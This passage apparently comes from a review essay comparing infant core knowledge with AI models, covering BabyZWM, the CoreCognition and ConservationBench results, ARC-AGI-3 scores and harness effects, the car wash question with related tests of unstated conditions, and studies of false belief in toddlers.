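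Aw and colleagues reply that every readout contains instructions of this kind, including the simple matching they used for other models. They compare their instructions to the prompt that specifies a language model's task. The comparison would work if the readouts were only the experimenter's tools, as probes are, and needed no counterpart in the infant. But an infant has to find objects for its own purposes, such as reaching for them, and nobody supplies the instructions. Aw and colleagues accept this when they treat the readout as part of the model, so they can't leave it out when they count what is innate.

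Their claim about learned content is better supported. The outline readout defines an object as whatever moves together, but it does not specify that a particular mug will move separately from a particular book. The network had to learn that from video, and the version trained with evenly spread patches learned it badly. The physics test depends even less on a built-in definition of an object. The researchers show the network where the hand went, and the network predicts whether the cup moves with it. For an empiricist, the physics test is better evidence than the outlines, even though its scoring is cruder.

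The labels for this line of research have also changed. Aw (2025) trained a related series of models on 800 hours of BabyView and presented the result as statistical learning with "minimal innate priors". Those models also performed their tasks without task-specific training examples. The change from minimal priors to architectural nativism suggests that the label depends heavily on whether one counts the procedures for querying a network as innate structure.

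Aw and colleagues raise the possibility that children learn the readouts during development, or put them together when they need them. Researchers could test whether the readouts can be learned by giving a network the same predictor but no hand-written readouts, and letting it discover which changes to make and what to compare, perhaps while it learns to reach for things. If a general learning rule found the object readout from a child's experience, the strongest reason to call BabyZWM nativist would disappear.

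## Tests built on core knowledge: CoreCognition, conservation tasks and ARC-AGI-3

Multimodal language models learn from far more text and pictures than any child encounters, and unlike BabyZWM, they can answer questions. Researchers have therefore used ideas from developmental psychology to test them. CoreCognition and ConservationBench adapt children's tasks into multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games meant to require only core knowledge. The models of 2024 and 2025 did badly on many of the children's tasks, but by late 2026 the best models had mastered the games.

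### CoreCognition: early and late abilities

CoreCognition has 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models on them. Luo and colleagues, all three of whom worked on CoreCognition, used its results on intentions and viewpoints to argue that models lack core knowledge.

One type of object permanence question uses a video in which a ball is hidden under one of several cups and the cups then change places. The model has to locate the ball. Each question is repeated several times with the answer options reordered, so a model gains nothing by favouring option A.

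The researchers sorted the abilities by Piaget's stages of development. The table gives percentages of correct answers for people recruited online and for three models.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Early | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Continuity of objects | Early | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Object permanence | Early | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
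| Spatial layout | Early | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| Constancy despite changes in appearance | Early | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 |
| Seeing what others see | Middle | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 83.3 |
| Conservation of quantity | Middle | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Categories within categories | Middle | 71.9 | 57.5 | 75.5 | 45.4 |
| Seeing what others want | Late | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 30.7 |
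| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 | 49.6 |
| Tool use | Late | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 94.8 |

Li and colleagues concluded that models are good at abilities children acquire late and poor at those they acquire early. GPT-4o fits this description. It beat people at judging intentions and using tools, but trailed them by 35 points on object permanence and by 49 on working out what others see from their viewpoint. QVQ-72B fits less well, because it did well on viewpoints but poorly on intentions. Five of the other seven reasoning models in the published results also scored higher on viewpoints than on intentions.

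The conclusion also depends on Piaget's ordering. Spelke's theory includes a core system for agents, so infants should have some grasp of what others want, but CoreCognition counts this as a late ability. Conservation of quantity, by contrast, is not one of her core systems. The results therefore show that models are clearly weak at tracking hidden objects, intuitive physics and taking another viewpoint, but not that they lack core knowledge as a whole.

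Larger models did not reliably overcome these weaknesses. Li and colleagues fitted a line relating model size to score for each ability. Seven of the nine early and middle abilities improved significantly less with size than the late ones did, and scores on seeing what others see fell as models got larger. On ten of the 12 abilities, reasoning models' scores did not differ significantly from those of similar models that answered directly. Giving models a short description of the concept being tested raised accuracy by more than six points, so some models may have had knowledge that they did not use.

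These comparisons cover models from roughly one period, the latest from early 2025. They show what difference a larger network made when training methods were similar, but they can't be used to predict the effect of later changes in training.

### Concept hacking

A model could pass a CoreCognition question because the scene resembles one in its training data. To detect this, Li and colleagues used a method they call *concept hacking*. They took 45 questions and made a second version of each, keeping the wording and the general look but changing the relevant fact so that the opposite answer became correct.

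One of the original items shows a bridge of constant width stretching into the distance, so its far end looks narrower. The altered version would show a bridge that actually narrows. A model that has only learned to treat narrowing as an effect of distance would get the original right and the altered version wrong. A model that assumes shapes are always as they appear would do the reverse. Only a model that can use the other cues in the picture should get both right.

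Most models scored above chance on both the original and altered questions, but below people. People did equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Some of the largest and best models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Other models showed the opposite pattern. The 45 pairs spread over the test are too few to show which abilities depend most on shortcuts, but the results do show that a good score on the original questions was poor evidence of competence.

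### Conservation: what if the quantity really changes?

Piaget's conservation tasks test whether a child understands that rearranging something does not change how much of it there is. In the best-known version, an adult lays out two equal rows of coins and spreads one out. Young children often say the longer row now has more coins, while older children know that both rows still have the same number.

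In the standard task, though, the correct answer is always that nothing has changed, so a model could pass by saying "the same" every time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, dealt with this by filming 192 conservation tasks and a matching control for each. Together these make up ConservationBench. It covers four quantities:

- *Number:* someone spreads out a row of coins. In the control, they also add a coin.
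- *Length:* someone moves a straw. In the control, they also shorten or lengthen it.
- *Volume:* someone pours liquid into a glass of a different shape. In the control, they leave a good deal of it behind.
- *Size:* someone reshapes a lump of playdough. In the control, they keep some of it in their hand.

The model receives 3 to 16 frames from the video. For the coins, it has to say whether the upper row has more, the lower row has more, or both have the same number. Guessing would get a third of the questions right, and both questions in a pair right 11% of the time. The table gives percentages for six people and five of the 112 models.

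| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Both in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 43.9 | 41.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 83.0 | 46.4 | 38.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The last row shows why the controls matter. This model is one of the smallest in the study, yet it had the highest score of any model when the quantity stayed the same, because it answered "the same" almost regardless of what happened. Across all 112 models, those that did better on the standard tasks tended to do worse on the controls.

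The chance of guessing both answers in a pair correctly is 11%, and 27 models scored higher than that. The best models of 2025 therefore got some information from the videos, though far less than people did. Luo and colleagues compare the paired scores with a chance level of 33%, which only three models exceeded, but that is the chance of guessing one answer correctly.

The bias towards "the same" comes mainly from language. When the researchers replaced every frame with a blank white image, 62 models still gave that answer roughly 70% to 85% of the time. They did so almost as often when they received only the question. One likely reason is that their training text includes descriptions of Piaget's experiments, in which the amount stays the same. On the standard tasks, the real videos lowered accuracy to about 60%, because models sometimes mistook a change in appearance for a change in quantity.

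Errors in perception don't fully explain the failures. In one control, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was shown liquid being poured from one glass to another, with some left behind. It wrote that the liquid seemed to have been divided between the two glasses, which was enough to answer the question. But it then compared the heights of the liquid and wrongly concluded that the amount was the same.

Written descriptions of the videos, produced by another model and checked by people, did not fix the problem either. Given these descriptions, 12 models still favoured "the same" for number and length, but for volume and size they switched to saying that the quantity had changed, even when it had not. Showing more frames made no consistent difference, and asking models to first describe what happened and then answer made them worse at number and length. Larger models were somewhat better at noticing real changes,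 but no better at the standard tasks.

The newest models in the study date from 2025. Its results are strong evidence that those models often relied on a verbal habit, but we can't infer from them how the models of late 2026 would do.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The computer scientist François Chollet designed tests that take core knowledge for granted and measure how quickly someone can learn with it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces this idea to a 2019 paper in which Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, given limited experience and innate priors. A *prior* is what a learner assumes before it starts a task. A test that required knowledge of chess or French would favour people who had studied them, so Chollet drew on Spelke's work and tried to require only knowledge that every person has.

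The original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The player studies a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces these puzzles with games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games may draw on four kinds of prior knowledge:

- Objects hold together, persist, move, collide and hide one another.
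- Shapes have simple geometrical properties, such as symmetry, holes, and an inside and an outside.
- Things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.

The designers exclude letters, numerals, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys, and in some games can also select a cell. One game, known only as tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps could get past only introductory levels.

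The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, which is the median for people who completed the level. Thinking does not count as an action. Although people could solve every game, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table shows how quickly models improved. "Standard" is ARC Prize's own setup, which is the same for every company's models. The last column gives the highest score ARC Prize lists for each model.

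| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The March score comes from Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, and the Opus 5 score from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists the highest scores for November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives that month's standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

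### What closed the gap?

In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly partly because the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. If the model had worked out what a key did, it had to work it out again on the next turn unless its brief notes recorded it. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

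GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the standard setup with one that uses OpenAI's method of managing memory, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

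Longer reasoning raised the score a great deal when the model's earlier reasoning was discarded, but hardly at all when it was kept. With reasoning turned off (the top-left and top-right scores), the adapted setup still raised the score by more than 60 points, even though there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the game's history may therefore matter as much as keeping the reasoning.

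Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the setup, or "harness". That is a fair account of the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. But the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months happened because the models themselves had become much better at the games, since both of those scores come from the standard setup. Astra outscored Claude Opus 5 in that setup even with reasoning turned off.

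Anthropic did not explain the jump in Opus 5's score, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests specially labelled data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how such training could work. A developer has a model invent puzzles of the right type, solve them and check the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process over millions of puzzles.

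The foundation believes that something like this happened with the earlier grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in a grid into ARC's colours, though the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set out to make the private games less like the public ones. Practice on invented games could still teach a model general habits of exploration, which would be a real skill, but one learned through training that infants don't get.

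Models probably struggled with ARC-AGI-3 more because they had to explore, remember and work out the goal than because they lacked core knowledge. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests require an understanding of objects and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3's games add physics and agents, but these seem less likely to explain such a large difference.

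A high score also doesn't require a model from one of the large companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline.

### Do models solve the games as an infant would?

Whatever Astra knows about objects came from training, but it needed little experience of each game. With the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A player who had to discover that objects persist, or that walls block movement, would waste many moves. Astra seems to start each game with useful expectations, much as people do. However, since thinking doesn't count as an action, it could also be ruling out many possibilities between moves.

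Astra's way of playing is quite unlike infant perception. It receives each frame as text, whereas a person sees coloured shapes. Its notes resemble algebra, listing coordinates, the rules for each mechanism and the order of planned moves. One note records the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes this approach as vindication, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, but he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

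Spelke's core systems, by contrast, respond automatically. The infants in the drawbridge study looked longer at the impossible event without notes or a goal. A model that represents a hidden block as a line of text can reason correctly about it without having such a system, just as an adult can calculate the path of a ball without being able to catch it.

That matters less for whether the model is competent. The private games are new to it, and it solves them efficiently, which is good evidence that its understanding of objects carries over to new cases of this type. But ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They also have no equivalent of the conservation controls, in which a familiar scene has an unfamiliar outcome. High scores on the games therefore don't show that the model would notice the liquid left behind in the glass.

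## The car wash question: unstated conditions in everyday reasoning

In the car wash question, someone who wants to wash their car must choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots the question, and all four recommended walking. The post spread widely, and researchers took up the question because it needs no specialist knowledge. To answer correctly, a model only has to infer an unstated condition and give it more weight than the short distance.

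### Early results for models and people

Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported results from a company that gives customers access to many models. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and explain its choice. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. When the company asked each model ten times, five, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose to drive every time, and 33 never did. Overall, 20% of the 530 answers were correct.

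Another company, Rapidata, gave the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. That is far better than the average model but worse than the best five. People had only two buttons to press, so some wrong answers may be due to inattention.

Some models gave the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten later runs, it made the same argument but recommended walking.

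The usual objection is that the question is ambiguous. Anyone who sincerely asks whether to walk presumably has some reason to consider it, so perhaps the car is already at the car wash. *The Car Wash Test*, a newsletter essay, argues instead that listeners in ordinary conversation assume the usual circumstances unless the speaker mentions something else, so here they would assume that the car is with its owner and can be driven.

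Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the models' errors, though it may explain some of the human answers. The models' typical argument was that walking such a short distance saves fuel, not that the car was already at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) also removed the ambiguity by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. The model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

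### The frame problem

Jo connects the question to the *frame problem*, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. In its original form, the problem is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged. Some early AI programs worked from a list of facts and a logical rule for the effects of each action. One rule might be that walking to the car wash puts the walker there. From that rule alone, the program can't work out where the car is afterwards, because it has no rule that walking leaves the car where it was.

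A programmer could add that rule, but would also have to specify that walking doesn't change the car's colour, the price of a wash or the day of the week. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, this could take almost 100,000 rules. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them.

It is harder to tell, in general, which of countless unstated facts matter to a decision. Driving to the car wash requires fuel, a working battery, a clear driveway and a car wash that is open. The list is endless, so nobody could check all of it before every trip. People usually think of the relevant condition without going through the others, but nobody has managed to write down a general rule for doing so.

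Language models can pick up the facts from text, so programmers don't need to write such rules. But writers leave out what readers already know. *SIMMER* (2026), a test of planning in the kitchen, found mistakes that fit this explanation. Models planned to cut raw meat and then vegetables on the same unwashed board, or left the oven on after the dish was ready. They also skipped steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing dirty eggshells before cracking them.

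### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Success on an earlier test of unstated knowledge is also hard to interpret. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine has to decide what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Answering both versions correctly seems to require knowing that a container has to be larger than its contents.

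By 2019, language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained on similar questions were scoring above 90%. These scores didn't settle whether the models had common sense, because word associations were enough to solve some items and the extra training had given the models practice at this kind of question. Seven years later, much stronger models still failed the car wash question.

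### Distance and the hidden condition

To find out how models weigh the distance against the need to bring the car, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested seven models whose weights are public. They measured each model's preference as *log-odds*:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Suppose a model gives "walk" a probability of 0.8 and "drive" 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of walking, so the score s, the natural logarithm of the odds, is about 1.4. A score of zero means no preference, and a negative score means a preference for driving. Lowering s by 2 divides the odds by about 7.4. Odds of 4 to 1 would become about 0.5 to 1, and the answer would change to "drive". Odds of 100 to 1 would become about 14 to 1, and the answer would still be "walk".

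The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two errands: washing the car, which always requires driving, and getting coffee, where the sensible choice depends on the distance. If the hidden condition overrode the distance, the car wash score would stay below zero even at 10 metres. Instead, both scores fell in much the same way as the distance grew, with the car wash score lower by a roughly constant amount.

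| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
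| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave walking about 4,400 times the probability of driving when the trip was for coffee, and 134 times when it was for the car wash. The unstated condition cut the odds of walking by a factor of 33, but the model's answer was still to walk. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question.

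The condition was not decisive for GPT-OSS-120B, the exception, either. Its car wash score also fell with distance, but its preference for walking was already so weak that a shift of ordinary size was enough to produce the right answer. Its answer to the original question alone would suggest more understanding than these scores do.

The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-4B, it was 13.9 at 10 metres and 10.1 on average. The researchers also measured an immediate answer, with no written reasoning, so the scores don't show what a model might answer after working through the problem.

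### When the condition no longer applies

A model that always recommends driving would answer the car wash question correctly without taking the car into account. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a few words. One pair changes the object to be moved from a couch to a lamp, and people agreed that this reverses the sensible choice. These pairs serve the same purpose as the conservation videos in which the quantity really changes.

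The table shows the percentage of answers that chose the option the hidden condition would require, such as driving. The last column covers only conditions like the one in the car wash question, where something has to be at the destination. The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, and the table includes five of them.

| | Condition applies | Condition absent | Applies, object must be there |
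|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 28 |

All ten models applied an absent condition more often than they missed a real one. The misses were concentrated in the car wash type, where the models averaged 73% correct, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.

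### Salience bias

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure *salience bias*, in which a prominent but irrelevant detail draws a model's attention away from what the task requires. Its test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that can't succeed, surrounded by numbers that invite calculation. One type of request involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model has to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan that ignores it.

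The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. Scores were lower on requests with more irrelevant figures. These results don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the designers rewrote and selected items until a strong model failed them. Every item also contains a trap, so a model that objected to ordinary requests too would not score any lower.

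SaliTrap is more useful for separating two kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 31% of the items without mentioning the problem. In another 13.5%, it recognised the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 failed more often in the second way (44% of items) than in the first (29%).

### Prompts that produce the right answer

Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's trials with no added instructions. When Jo added an instruction to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, the model passed 17 of 20, although the instruction contained no facts about cars. It passed all 20 when Jo also added details about the user and some further background.

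The second step seems to matter most. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described it in terms of the person. Once the model wrote that the car needed to get there, its next words were likely to follow from that.

The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score in 100 trials with the same short instruction. When the instruction was placed inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, the model scored 0% or 30%, depending on the user profile. Jo attributes the drop to other instructions that encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one trial, the model recommended walking and then wrote an analysis that correctly identified the need to bring the car.

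Walking was never the right answer in Jo's experiments, so they can't show whether the instruction made the model better at judging when to drive or just more inclined to say drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three other prompts on four models, using their paired scenarios. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably widened the gap between answers with and without the condition, by four points. That combination was DeepSeek R1 with a prompt to break the goal into steps, which is close to Jo's instruction. A fourth prompt, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, made the same model apply absent conditions 31 points more often.

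Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) reported much greater harm from similar prompts in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, but they relied on a language model to mark the answers, which can produce serious errors. When Li, Zhang and colleagues described the hidden condition to a marking model, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to scenarios where the condition didn't apply.

### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

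A model may recommend walking to the car wash because it lacks the knowledge that the car must be there, or because it has that knowledge and doesn't use it. If the knowledge is missing, the model should also fail when asked about it directly, and an instruction that adds no facts shouldn't help. A model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it should do well on the direct question, improve when it has to state the goal first, and perhaps give different answers on different tries.

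Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking and Jo then asked how the car would get washed, the model corrected itself in 95% of trials, though this question gives a strong hint. The log-odds also show that the need for the car affected even the wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four models had recognised an impossibility and complied anyway. When they asked about the underlying fact without the distracting details, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. But the models had already shown in these cases that they knew the fact, so the result is little evidence about the requests where they never noticed a problem. For some of those requests, the models may lack the relevant knowledge.

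In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model might not use what it knows because two associations compete, and the model tends to follow the one that was more frequent in training. Text often links short distances with walking, but seldom explains that a car wash requires a car. On 500 everyday questions with such a conflict, the models they tested had error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a separate test about scientists, models often chose the wrong person even though they answered correctly when asked only about the deciding fact.

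Li, Krishnan and Padman used probes to detect from two models' internal states whether a hidden condition applied, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied the internal state from a prompt that stated the condition into a run where it was unstated. This raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, so information that a probe can read may not affect the answer. The probes may also have detected differences in wording between the versions, which would not require the model to understand the condition.

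If models usually have the relevant knowledge, these failures are poor evidence that text can't teach everyday facts. They suggest that learning a fact is easier than learning when it matters. The failures don't directly favour nativism, since nobody is born knowing about car washes. A nativist could at most claim that people start with the expectation that things stay where they are until something moves them, and that this expectation comes to mind more readily than a fact learned from text.

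### Newer models and new versions of the question

The original question is now a weak test because its answer is widely available online and may be in the training data. In one session run by Opper, the company behind the 53-model test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all recommended driving. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 did the same in another Opper session, and Claude Fable 5 called the question "a classic trick question". However, in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a broader but undated poll, 36 of 49 models recommended walking.

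The account by Hu and colleagues suggests why publishing the question could fix this one error without fixing others. A model that has often seen the short distance and the car wash together can learn which of them matters in that combination, but it may still fail when a similar conflict involves things that rarely appear together. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on new scenarios of the car wash type, which suggests that even a capable model could be weak at resolving such conflicts.

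Familiarity can't explain every success, though. The five models that passed all ten runs in February did so within days of the original post, too soon to have been trained on it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, also chose correctly every time in the new scenarios where an object had to be at the destination. But it passed only 44.5% of the items in SaliTrap, and when the hidden condition was absent from the paired scenarios, it still applied that condition 18% of the time. These tests of new versions include no models from after the first half of 2026. Models from late 2026 are much stronger and would probably do better, but their answers to the original question are not enough to show it.

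## The false belief task: reading minds from text

The car wash question depends on an unstated fact about a car. When people deal with each other, the unstated fact is often what somebody knows or wrongly believes. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and predict their actions from these. The standard test is the false belief task, in which a child or a model has to predict what someone who believes something untrue will do.

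### The Sally-Anne task

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket. The test works only if Sally's belief is false, because if she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by naming its location without considering what Sally believes.

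Children usually start to pass the false belief task at about four, according to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025). By then they have heard years of talk about what people think and want, which fits an empiricist account. But the task also requires a child to follow a story, understand the question and hold back what they themselves know. A younger child might understand Sally's mistake and still fail, just as Piaget's infants may have known where the hidden toy was. Researchers who suspected this turned to tests without words.

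### Where toddlers look

In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon tested 15-month-olds using violation of expectation. The infants looked longer when a person's action didn't fit what that person believed, even if the belief was false. Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested 25-month-olds using *anticipatory looking*, which measures where a child looks just before something happens.

In their films, a woman sat behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. A bear puppet hid a ball in one of the boxes, the windows lit up with a sound, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. After two such practice trials, each child saw one of two tests:

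- The puppet put the ball in the left box and then moved it to the right box while the woman watched. She then turned away.
- The puppet put the ball in the left box. The woman turned away, and only then did the puppet move the ball to the right box.

In both tests, the puppet took the ball away before the woman turned back. The windows lit up again, and the researchers recorded where the child looked first. The woman should reach for the place where she last saw the ball, which is the right-hand box in the first test and the left-hand box in the second. A child who just looked at the ball's last location would look at the right-hand box in both tests. Of the 36 children tested, 20 met the conditions for inclusion, and most of them looked at the correct side.

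Later attempts to repeat this result have failed. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, used almost the same films with 160 children, and two of the original authors took part. Only 49 children met the conditions, and 22 of them looked at the correct side first, about what chance would produce. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already reported two failures, one with 48 two- to three-year-olds and one with 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, 7 of 22 younger children looked first at the place that matched the false belief.

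These failures don't show that toddlers lack the ability. In the replication by Kampis and colleagues, only 54% of the attentive children looked at the correct side in the second practice trial, when the woman had seen everything and so had a true belief. If the films don't get children to predict even that, they can't test whether children understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues concluded that nobody should cite the 2007 result as evidence for early understanding, or the replications as evidence against it.

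Even a successful result would have a simpler explanation. A toddler might notice that Sally missed the move and conclude that she doesn't know where the marble is, without concluding that she thinks it is in the basket. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* raises this possibility about an earlier experiment in which children could move a mat to show what they expected. About half of them (24 of 47) moved it to the box that held the object, whether the character's belief was true or false.

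### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies 2 is a collaboration set up to resolve the dispute. It includes Baillargeon, Southgate and several researchers who had failed to replicate early findings. Its first study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested only whether people look differently depending on whether an agent knows a fact. The participants were 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

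Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran into a tunnel with two exits and hid in a box beside one of them, and the bear followed. While the bear was inside the tunnel, an eye-tracker or webcam recorded which exit the participant looked at. In four practice trials, the bear always saw where the mouse went. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either watched the move or was gone from the time the mouse entered the tunnel until it settled in the second box.

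The table gives the time spent looking at the exit beside the mouse as a percentage of the time spent looking at either exit. The figures follow from the manuscript's statistical estimates, which Zimmer, a co-author, reproduces.

| Viewers | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58 | 38 |
| Toddlers | 56 | 66 |

The adults behaved as predicted. When the bear didn't know where the mouse was, they even tended to expect the bear at the wrong exit. Toddlers looked towards the mouse in both cases, but more when the bear didn't know where it was, the opposite of the prediction. Unlike the 2007 films, these films got toddlers to predict actions. In the last practice trial, toddlers spent about 62% of the time looking at the correct exit.

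The researchers came up with several explanations after the experiment. The toddlers may have been unable to follow so many events. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals, especially when the bear was watching, whereas toddlers mostly followed the mouse. A more generous explanation is that the toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to reveal itself so that the game could continue.

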